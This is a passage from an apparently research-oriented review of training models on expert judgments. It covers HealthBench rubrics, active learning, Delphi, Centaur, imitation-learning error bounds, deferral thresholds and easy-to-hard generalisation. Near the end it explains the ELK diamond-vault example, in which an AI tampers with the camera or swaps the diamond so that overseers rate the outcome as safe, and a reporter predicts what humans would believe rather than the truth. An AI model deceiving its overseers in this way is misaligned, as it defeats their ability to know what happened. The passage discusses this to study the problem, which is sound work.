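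Suppose p is 1% and K is large enough not to matter. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the limit by 32%, from 2.5σ to 3.3σ, but going from 100,000 to a million raises it by only 14%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results. A large reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiments did not test human inconsistency. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, but a pretrained judge can often generalise between them.

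A larger model can make up for some missing labels. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports that its reward models improved with both size and data, but the larger models' advantage shrank as the data grew. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) finds that reward models' pretraining error falls predictably as the models get larger.

Better labels may help more than extra ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs from public datasets did not improve on their initial reward model. They also had annotators check existing pairs in three ways, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0:

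- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points.
- Annotators who also saw guidelines for the case and a list of desirable qualities raised it by 1.1.
- Annotators who followed the full procedure, which required a search engine for factual claims and running any code, raised it by 3.2.

These results suggest that a model learns more from labels based on research than from labels based on a quick look. The test covered only one round of training, and each method used a different set of pairs, although models trained on the three unchecked sets had scored within 0.6 points of one another. The test also compared the methods per label, not per hour of work, so a model could still learn more per hour from quick labels if research takes long enough.

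### Writing the reasons into a rubric

An expert's verdict on one answer is little help in judging the next answer to the same question. A *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points attached, lets the expert specify what a good answer needs before seeing any answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions, uses rubrics. Physicians read a conversation and write criteria for the next reply, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model then checks whether a reply meets each criterion. A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

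Suppose someone writes that they have had a fever, a headache and a stiff neck since yesterday and asks how much ibuprofen to take. A physician writes three criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to get emergency care now | +8 | Yes |
| Asks about a rash or confusion | +4 | No |
| Suggests taking more than the dose on the packet | −6 | Yes |

The reply earns 8 − 6 = 2 points out of a possible 12, or 17%. If the grader misses the dangerous dose, the score rises to 8/12, or 67%. A single grading error can change the score this much when a rubric is short.

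*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries in Google's search results. The rubrics contained 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked each criterion in a separate request. About 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. Physicians had written 85% of all the criteria each for a single conversation, while the other 15% applied to many conversations. A rubric can therefore grade any number of answers to its own question but is mostly useless for other questions.

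### Comparing graders with experts

To check its grader, HealthBench also has physicians decide whether replies meet some of the general criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually two physicians judged the same reply on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of these cases.

Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time. HealthBench therefore uses *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Always answering "met" gives an F1 of about 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which means it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

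Newer models have not clearly closed the remaining gap. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, tested its graders on 52 English cases from the original data. They scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. For all 11 models tested in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge trained to match physicians did. A stricter grader may still rank models in the right order, but its scores are harder to compare with a physician's.

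Graders can also compare whole pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Each task took an expert seven hours on average. Other experts ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models, spending over an hour on each comparison. A model trained to imitate these comparisons agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

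The five-point gap does not show how close the grader is to the best possible score. Suppose experts choose between two pieces of work, and 82.4% prefer the same one in every comparison. Two experts then agree 71% of the time (.824² + .176²), but a grader that always picks the more popular piece agrees with an expert 82.4% of the time. If experts are instead unanimous on 42% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 71% of the time, but no grader can do better than 71%. The best possible score lies somewhere between 71% and 82.4%. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider their grader a full substitute.

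Correcting for strict or lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on random slips. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but were no higher when the medical question was uncertain. Filling in missing details before asking an expert should therefore help, though only modestly, since missing context and ambiguity explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

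### Faults in the rubric

A rubric can omit something important even when there is agreement about each criterion. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting false statements into answers and grading the original and altered versions separately. It found that rubrics could miss these errors. In the ibuprofen example, a reply could falsely add that meningitis is never contagious and lose no points, because the physician did not anticipate that mistake.

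Criteria can also be badly written. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The model flagged 29.6% of criteria for combining several requirements and 65.4% for being too rigid or poorly matched to the purpose. These figures are rough, since another model might flag fewer. Combining requirements can lower or raise a score. If a criterion requires asking about both rash and confusion, a reply that asks about only one gets no points, but it would get half if the criterion were split. If asking about either is enough, the same reply gets full points, and splitting the criterion would lower its score.

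A developer can find some of these faults by also asking the expert for an overall verdict on a few answers. If the expert prefers a lower-scoring answer, either the rubric is missing something or the grader has misread it.

### Recording how experts reach their answers

A rubric records the standards an expert applies but not how she investigates. During five hours of research, a fact-checker makes many smaller judgments about which sources to open and which figures to trust. Developers could save her searches, notes and provisional conclusions, then train a model to predict each step. Evans and colleagues collected a minimal version of such a record, with three timed answers for each question.

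Liu and colleagues tested a simpler way to reuse expert work. Before a language model labelled a new pair of answers, their software found similar pairs that people had already checked, and put those in the prompt. The final reward model scored 0.9 points higher than it did with labels that language models made without the examples. Full records of an expert's research might help more, but they would take longer to collect and would often contain dead ends.

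An expert may also struggle to explain her verdicts, as the fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues did, or give reasons other than those that guided her. A log of her searches and the pages she visited doesn't depend on her memory, but it misses anything she did in her head. A model trained on the log could learn to open the right pages without learning what to look for in them.

### Judges that reason before they score

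A learned judge can also learn to reason without being shown anyone's reasoning. Developers let it write out an argument before its verdict and reward it when the verdict matches the expert's. The expert still provides only the final answer, but the model can use more computation to work out how to reach it. *RM-R1* (2025) trained judges of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters this way and found that larger models improved more.

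Reasoning about every case is slow and expensive, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built a judge that reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain. They trained it in two stages:

1. For fast judgments, the model reads two answers, A and B, and immediately outputs one letter. Training raises the probability of the letter that matches the recorded preference and discourages any other output.
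2. For slow judgments, a trigger word in the prompt makes the model write out its reasoning before choosing. It gets a reward of 1 for the right choice, 0 for the wrong one and −1 if it ignores the required format.

When the judge is in use, it always makes a fast judgment first. The software then measures the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the total probability the model gave to other words. The model reasons slowly only if both measures show less confidence than the average for training cases it judged correctly. For example, if it gives A 52%, B 46% and other words 2%, it will probably stop to reason. If it gives A 97% and B almost all the rest, it will answer immediately.

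The table compares versions of this judge with the reward model that Liu and colleagues built on the same underlying model, Qwen3-8B.

| Judge | Preference pairs used for training | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, no reasoning | 26 million | 83.2 |
| Fast judgments only | 20,000 | 77.6 |
| Slow judgments only | 20,000 | 84.2 |
| Slow judgments only when uncertain | 20,000 | 84.3 |

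With 20,000 pairs, reasoning raised the average by almost seven points, enough to beat a judge trained on over a thousand times as many pairs. That is far fewer labels, but the comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning. Qwen3 had already learned to reason in its original training, and the 20,000 pairs don't include the data used for that. The judge without reasoning also did slightly better on two of the three benchmarks, so its lower average comes entirely from the third.

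Reasoning only when uncertain used 22.5% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) than reasoning every time. The reduction was 39% on the easiest benchmark but only 6% on the hardest, where the judge was often unsure. The judge also skips reasoning when it is confident but wrong. For example, it might accept the hospital waiting list figure because it matches an official table, and miss the footnote that a closer look would have found.

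Reasoning cannot replace missing facts either. Liu and colleagues compared their best standard reward model with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest effort setting, on a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The reasoning model scored higher overall (86.2 to the reward model's 80.0) but lower on knowledge questions (67.5 to 76.6). A model that judges political claims would need to search for evidence as well as reason about it.

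### Choosing which questions to ask

When each answer takes hours, asking about the right cases could save a lot of work. This is the aim of *active learning*, which repeats a simple loop:

1. Experts label a small, random set of cases.
2. The developer trains a judge on all the labels so far.
3. The judge predicts the answer to every unlabelled case.
4. Software selects the cases whose labels should improve the judge most.
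5. Experts label those cases, and the loop returns to step 2.

Experts are usually asked about the cases where the judge is least certain. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 50%, the expert's answer provides one bit of information. If it gives 95% and is well calibrated, the answer provides only about 0.29 bits on average, because the expert will usually confirm the prediction.

But the judge may be uncertain because experts are divided. Boerstler and colleagues found that people contradicted themselves most on close calls, and physicians grading HealthBench disagreed mainly on borderline replies. Another label on such a case may be little better than random. Identifying these cases in advance would help, but Borgohain and Mariathas could not do so reliably. Their best predictor of physician disagreement had a ROC AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and models using a numerical summary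 of the full text scored slightly below 0.5.

Another approach is to look for cases similar to those the model has already got wrong. Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs that people had checked, then retrieved similar unlabelled pairs. They retrieved up to eight new pairs for each wrong prediction, up to four for a correct prediction made with 60% confidence, and one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models labelled the new pairs, which saved human work, but the reported gain also includes the benefit of adding examples to those models' prompts.

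Some researchers report that active learning needs fewer labels. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) designed two selection methods for preferences and found that they learned more efficiently than existing methods on real and synthetic data. *ActiveDPO* (2025) measures uncertainty from the language model's gradients and reports good results across several models and datasets.

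*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from actively selecting preference pairs. The researchers trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters directly on pairs chosen either at random or by an active method, which first picked the prompts where the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers where its implied preference was strongest. Active selection won no more comparisons than random choice in most tests and did worse in some, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its main advantage was preventing some small models from losing much of their general ability during training.

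AI models provided all the labels in this study, and the extra computing time matters less when an expert takes five hours to answer. The lack of improvement is harder to dismiss. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs so little steering that almost any varied sample will work. However, they tested only one selection method, and it did not look for cases where the choice between answers was close. Random choice also works best when useful cases are common. If only 1% of claims depend on how a table counts patients, 100 random claims will contain about one such case, and a good selection method could find many more.

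Some expert answers should still come from random cases, because a judge's accuracy on only the cases that confuse it will be a poor guide to how it performs in use. But with 50 random test cases, the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. A developer with only 100 expert answers may therefore be unable to tell whether choosing the questions carefully made any difference.

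## Cases unlike the training examples

Testing a learned model on a random set of cases shows how well it does on similar cases, but not whether it has learned the human judge's reasons. This is because two different rules can give the same answers on every training and test case and different answers elsewhere.

### Two rules that fit the same answers

Suppose a fact-checker has judged 1,000 claims about numbers of people. She calls a claim true if its figure matches an official table and the table counts the same thing as the claim. A model trained on her verdicts could learn the simpler rule that a claim is true whenever its figure matches an official table.

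| Claim | Figure matches a table? | Table counts people? | Simpler rule | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university has 40,000 students | Yes | Yes | True | True |
| A town has 9,000 unemployed people | No | Yes | False | False |
| Seven million patients are on a waiting list | Yes | No, it counts cases | True | False |

If the archive contains only the first two kinds of claim, both rules score 100%, and more labels from the same archive can't distinguish between them. If 1% of the archive is of the third kind, the simpler rule scores 99%, and a random test of 100 claims has a 37% chance of including none of that kind. If a health charity then uses a model that follows the simpler rule on a batch of claims about hospitals, 30% of which are of the third kind, the model's accuracy falls to 70%.

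Asking the expert about cases where the model is least certain may not help, because a model that has learned the simpler rule could be very confident about the hospital claims. Someone has to suspect the flaw and look for cases where the two rules differ.

Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) describe a likely example in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*. They fine-tuned a language model on ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios with human labels. The model reached 96.93% accuracy on the utilitarian part and 78.61% on the virtue part. They then found that the position of the answers in the utilitarian data was biased, which had probably inflated the score. A model can do well on such data by learning where the preferred scenario usually appears, without learning anything about utilitarianism.

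### Delphi's training and test scores

Delphi, a model of moral judgment that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is a useful test because its developers, its critics and the public all looked for cases it would get wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) trained it on their Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. They drew these from existing datasets, with about 1.5 million coming from Social Chemistry. The total overstates how many separate decisions people made, because many of the judgments are automatic rewordings of others. For instance, software turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a statement that doing so is rude, for Delphi to reject.

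Most of the labels were quick judgments by crowdworkers about situations described in a line or so. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) note in the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, that the workers were also mainly educated, white Americans. Delphi is better evidence about how models generalise from human judgments than about how well they reproduce careful ones.

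The developers began with an 11-billion-parameter language model that already had extra training on commonsense questions. They trained it to label each situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and to give a short phrase such as "it's rude".

Delphi's headline accuracy on new examples from the Norm Bank was 92.8%. Three crowdworkers rated whether each written answer was plausible, and the majority decided. This is an easier test than reproducing the original label. When Delphi had to choose among three classes, it was right 80.4% of the time. Always choosing the most common class would have scored 40.6%, and GPT-3, a leading language model of the period, scored at most 50.0%.

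Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by adding details to simpler ones. For example, Delphi classified mowing the lawn late at night as unacceptable, but as acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". It judged 88.7% of these situations correctly, compared with 75.4% for the better of two versions of GPT-3. The added details always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match.

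In a test with a smaller model, Jiang and colleagues found that varied examples helped more than numerous ones. They trained one copy only on simple situations such as "speaking", and another on a mix that included detailed ones such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second copy had a seventh as many examples but was more accurate, at 89.7% against 87.1%. A developer with few expert answers might therefore do better to vary the circumstances of each case than to collect many simple ones.

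### Where Delphi broke down

Delphi labelled practising the drums at 12:00 or 12:15 "okay" but at 12:30 "rude". It labelled torturing a cat in secret "cruel" but torturing one "if others don't see it" "okay". It also rated genocide as acceptable "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions could wrongly reverse a verdict. A model that added up the good and bad associations of the words in a description would make such mistakes, but would still judge most everyday situations correctly.

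Users soon found more failures. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called it okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called spending $15 billion wasteful. People also easily got racist and sexist answers from it. Within days its website carried a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to accept three conditions before asking a question. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". These failures were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show that the 92.8% did not apply to whatever the public chose to ask.

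The developers systematically tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements and 6.07% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the developers changed "have" to "should have", overall disagreement fell to 0.2%. The difference may be a sensible response to the wording, since poor people in many places are denied rights they ought to have, but the developers counted every disagreement as a bias.

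To improve Delphi, the team selected 78,131 questions that people had asked the public version, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three crowdworkers check each answer. Adding the corrections to the training data reduced the share of human rights statements that the model disagreed with from 1.3% to 0.68%. Accuracy on the Norm Bank hardly changed, because few of its test cases were of the kind that had caused trouble.

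They also built a hybrid that breaks a situation into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each, adds verdicts from ten written moral rules, and looks for the most consistent combination. It was 3.7% more accurate on difficult questions from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

### Objections to Delphi, and the reply

Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the whole project within weeks in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), which they revised as *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that averaging guesses works for the weight of an ox because anyone can check the weight, but that moral questions have no answer that can be checked this way. Prejudice against Roma people is common in much of Europe, and a model that learned from the majority there could learn it too.

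They also argue that a model which outputs moral judgments prescribes how people should act, whatever its developers intend. Societies revise their views through argument, as they did over slavery, but nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible. In their view, greater accuracy would not solve these problems.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive. It predicts what people believe, as in "people think abandoning babies is bad", and they do not claim that its answers are moral truths. They say it is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. They also accept that learning from common opinion is not enough, and cite Rawls's later view that principles of justice must sometimes overrule such opinion.

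The reply is a fair account of the training, but Delphi outputs "it's bad" rather than "most of these crowdworkers would call this bad", so a user could easily take it as advice. Naming the people whose judgments the model predicts would answer part of the objection, but it would not help someone challenge a decision based on the model.

Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi judges short descriptions with almost no context, and that people can choose differently when they read about a moral dilemma than when they face it in virtual reality. Using any model trained on descriptions to judge real events is therefore a distribution shift.

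### Wording and newer models

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard questionnaires about morality and found that it could reject both a statement and its near-opposite. Newer language models seem less sensitive to simple rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5, and each gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rates could differ from these results by about 20 percentage points.

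Changing how a question is asked has larger effects. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) kept each moral conflict the same but varied where the instructions appeared and the order in which the model had to give the parts of its answer. Verdicts under these structured formats agreed 67.6% of the time. With a third, free-form format included, only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across all three.

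Training can reduce one kind of inconsistency and worsen another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained to argue about moral questions using rewards that it generated itself. Reversing the order of two options changed 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But the share of cases in which it accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. A developer who tested only the order of options would have missed this increase.

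### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on a much wider range of behaviour. They collected over 10 million choices from more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, wrote each experiment out as text, and fine-tuned a large language model to predict the choices. These were mostly quick decisions too, but the researchers tested Centaur separately on several kinds of new case, which a single accuracy figure would combine.

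The researchers first tested Centaur on people they had left out of the training data. It predicted their choices better than the original language model did and, in nearly every experiment, better than models psychologists had designed for that task. This shows that Centaur generalises to new people in familiar experiments.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the original language model in three further tests, which differed from the training experiments. The first replaced the story around a decision task, so that players travelled by magic carpet instead of spaceship. The second offered three options where similar training tasks had two. The third used logical reasoning problems, which the training experiments did not cover.

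*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) disputes what these successes show. The paper tested Centaur with the task instructions removed or replaced with a misleading one, such as an order to always output the same letter. A person given that order would behave very differently, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, and did so better than the psychologists' models. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier choices, so it can often predict the next one by continuing the pattern, whatever the instructions are.

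The order to repeat a letter is an odd test because nothing in Centaur's training resembled it. A model could ignore that order and still use ordinary instructions. A more informative experiment would make a realistic change to the instructions, record how people's choices shift and check whether the predictions shift with them. Even so, the criticism identifies a second rule that fits the data, which is to predict from earlier choices alone. If those choices are enough, good predictions under a new story don't show that the model understood the story.

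### Small errors in a long chain

A model can also create unfamiliar cases through its own mistakes. Suppose it imitates a fact-checker's whole investigation, choosing each search and source in turn, and has a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 20 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − .99²⁰, or about 18%.

The real problem may be worse, because the fact-checker rarely opened the wrong table and carried on as if it were right. After one mistake, the model faces a situation that her investigations did not cover, and it may make others. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too. A mistake at the first of T steps then spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. If ε is the chance of a first mistake at each step, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

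ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

If every step after a mistake is also wrong, a 20-step task with a 1% error rate has about 2 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.2 if no mistake led to another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the bound for plain imitation as T²ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the error rate, and each step adds at most 1 to the loss. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the loss from mistakes.

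Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the expert's own demonstrations.
2. Let the model do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would do in each of them.
4. Add her answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat from step 2.

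After enough rounds, the bound becomes uTε′ plus a constant, where ε′ is the error rate on the situations that the models reached and u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If she can recover quickly, u is small and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. With u = 2 and ε′ = 1%, the bound for 20 steps is 0.4 plus the constant. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

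In a kart-racing game, a model that simply imitated the expert kept falling off the track even when given more demonstrations, but a model trained with DAgger no longer fell off after 15 rounds. DAgger takes more of the expert's time, because she must keep answering questions about situations she would have avoided. The corrections to Delphi applied a similar idea to single judgments, using labels for questions people had asked rather than ones researchers had thought of.

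Later work gives a better guarantee for plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the performance gap between the model and the expert can grow only in proportion to T when training uses cross-entropy, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model uses one policy at every step. A demonstration of a longer task contains more steps to learn from, so with a fixed number of demonstrations, ε can shrink roughly as 1/T, which makes T²ε roughly proportional to T. They also prove that asking the expert during the task cannot guarantee a better result without further assumptions.

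The result holds only if the model can represent the expert's policy. The model can't do this when a fact-checker relies on a phone call or a memory that isn't in its input, or when the fact-checker is inconsistent. DAgger can still help in such cases, but it can't supply information that the model doesn't receive.

### Answering only when confident

A confidence threshold is the simplest way to carry out Ought's idea of passing uncertain questions back to a person. The model answers only when its confidence is above the threshold.

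Suppose that a calibrated model judges 1,000 claims, and that a fact-checker needs five hours for each claim it passes on. It is 95% confident about 400 claims, 85% about 300, 70% about 200 and 55% about 100. If her answers are the standard, the options are:

| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Claims answered | Errors | Error rate | Fact-checker's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,000 | 170 | 17.0% | 0 |
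| 70% | 900 | 125 | 13.9% | 500 |
| 85% | 700 | 65 | 9.3% | 1,500 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 3,000 |

Handing over the first 100 claims prevents 45 errors and takes about 11 hours of her time per error prevented. The next 200 take about 17 hours per error prevented, and the 300 after that take about 33. If an error does as much harm as losing 20 hours of her time, the model should defer when its chance of being wrong is above 5/20, or 25%. It should therefore hand over the 300 claims where its confidence is 70% or lower.

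All of this depends on calibration. If the mix of claims changes and the model is right about only 80% of the claims where it is 95% confident, the last row has 80 errors instead of 20, and the confidence scores would not show the extra errors. The simpler rule about official tables would cause this kind of failure.

Most evidence suggests that calibration gets worse under distribution shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared many methods on images, text and other data, and found that the methods' confidence estimates became less reliable as the shift grew. Adjusting a model's confidence using familiar data calibrated it well on similar data but helped much less on shifted data. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best overall, and about five networks gave much of the benefit.

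Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured how unfamiliar questions affect deferral. They gave a question-answering model a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions and required 80% accuracy on those it answered. When the model's own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer 48% of them. A second model, trained to predict the first model's mistakes using some unfamiliar questions of a different kind, raised this to 56%. The gain suggests that a few examples of one kind of shift can help with another.

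In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they could answer a question. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there. All three studies used models much weaker than current ones, which may be better calibrated. But the studies used questions with known answers, and a developer has far fewer chances to check a model that predicts slow human judgments.

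A fact-checker should therefore also review a random sample of the answers the model is confident about. If she checks 60 and finds no errors, the error rate among all the confident answers is probably below 5%, since a higher rate would produce an error-free sample less than 5% of the time. At five hours each, the 60 checks take 300 hours, and she has to repeat them when the mix of cases changes. The method works only if she can judge the cases herself and nothing is searching for the model's mistakes, as a second model trained to maximise the first model's scores would.

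## Questions harder than the judges can answer

Spot checks reveal a model's confident mistakes only if the person checking can recognise them. If everyone in a fact-checking office misreads the table of hospital waiting lists, they will mislabel claims that depend on it and miss the model's mistakes on those claims. Other questions need more expertise than the available judges have. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, cite a finding that PhD holders and PhD students can get up to 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong, even though these have objective answers.

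A developer might still want a model to answer these questions, especially if its pretraining covered far more material than any judge has read. The simplest plan is to train the model on questions that judges can answer and hope that it also does well on the harder ones.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the risk with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each one, and picks one that people would rate as keeping the diamond safe. But some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone.

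To predict the picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the fake or the tampering in its internal calculations. The developers therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on simple situations, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can easily tell what happened. It could learn either of two methods:

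- A *direct translator* finds what has happened in the system's internal calculations and expresses it in human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

Both methods give the right answer whenever a person would. If the training labels contain no mistakes, the two have the same loss, so training doesn't favour either one. If the labels do contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it predicts the mistakes too. When a theft is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

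Evans and colleagues wanted to predict people's judgments, so a human simulator would have suited them, but it is useless to someone who needs to know where the diamond is.

Better labels can rule out some human simulators. Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person run the vault and try to fool an observer. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, but the operator knows what he did and can label the case correctly. A model that simulates the observer would get this case wrong, while one that simulates a person who checks all 100 would get it right. The second model would still miss a theft based on physics nobody understands.

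AI assistants might help people learn that physics and label even harder cases. But finding useful patterns by training a network may take much less computation than explaining them to people. In that case, the network would still use patterns that even the best-informed judges hadn't learned, and a simulation of those judges could again fit every label.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case where it fails. Their argument shows that training on easy questions could produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

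### Training on easy questions

Hase and colleagues measured how well language models answer hard questions after learning only from easy ones. They compared a model trained on easy questions with one trained on hard questions and one given no examples at all, testing all three on hard questions. From the three accuracies they calculated the *supervision gap recovered*:

(easy − none) / (hard − none)

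If the model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the result is 8/10, or 80%.

The questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues defined difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Easy word problems, for example, took two or three steps, and hard ones took six to eleven. Some models were fine-tuned, while others only received eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The models usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the supervision gap.

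"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" suggests that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills a model already has from pretraining, for easy and hard questions alike. It also reports that easy examples can work better than hard ones when a developer can afford more of them or when their labels contain fewer errors. Both conditions are likely when a hard question takes an expert five hours.

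A model can score high on this measure without being good at hard questions. In the example above, even the model trained on hard questions gets 40% of them wrong. The hardest questions were also at about college level, and ordinary pretraining text probably contains a lot of material at that level. Hase and colleagues noted that performance may begin to fall when the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions is large enough.

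Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got less encouraging results when they defined difficulty by how language models perform. For each of six datasets, they collected the results of more than 4,000 models and fitted a standard formula from educational testing, the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is the ability of the model and β is the difficulty of the question. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question as the opponent. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has a 73% chance.

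Researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on the groups closest in difficulty. As the gap in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and some models did worse than with no training. Training on the easiest or the hardest questions did not give consistent gains across the whole range. Some groups were small, with only about 117 questions each in one science dataset, so a model had little to learn from.

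Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies define difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider hard are often not the ones models get wrong. The correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models was .49 in one mathematics dataset and −.08 in another. They conclude that human ratings are poorly suited to studying language models. But for a developer who needs labels, difficulty for people is what matters, because it determines which questions judges can answer. A set of questions that are easy for people may include many that are hard for models, which would make it better training data than Kordi and colleagues' easiest group. Differing definitions can't be the whole explanation, since Hase and colleagues also got good results with a model-based measure of difficulty.

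Other results conflict too. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) divided training problems into five difficulty levels and found that models trained on the hardest two did better at every level than models trained on the easier three. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems alone did much worse than training on easy problems or on the full set. The results may differ because a model learns little from problems it never solves, so the effect of training on the hardest problems would depend on how hard they are for that model.

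Kordi and colleagues cite a finding from the mathematics work that may be the most relevant one for learned judges. Reward models could generalise from easy problems to hard ones, although models that wrote solutions did not necessarily do so. If that holds more widely, a judge trained on easy cases could help supervise work on harder ones.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

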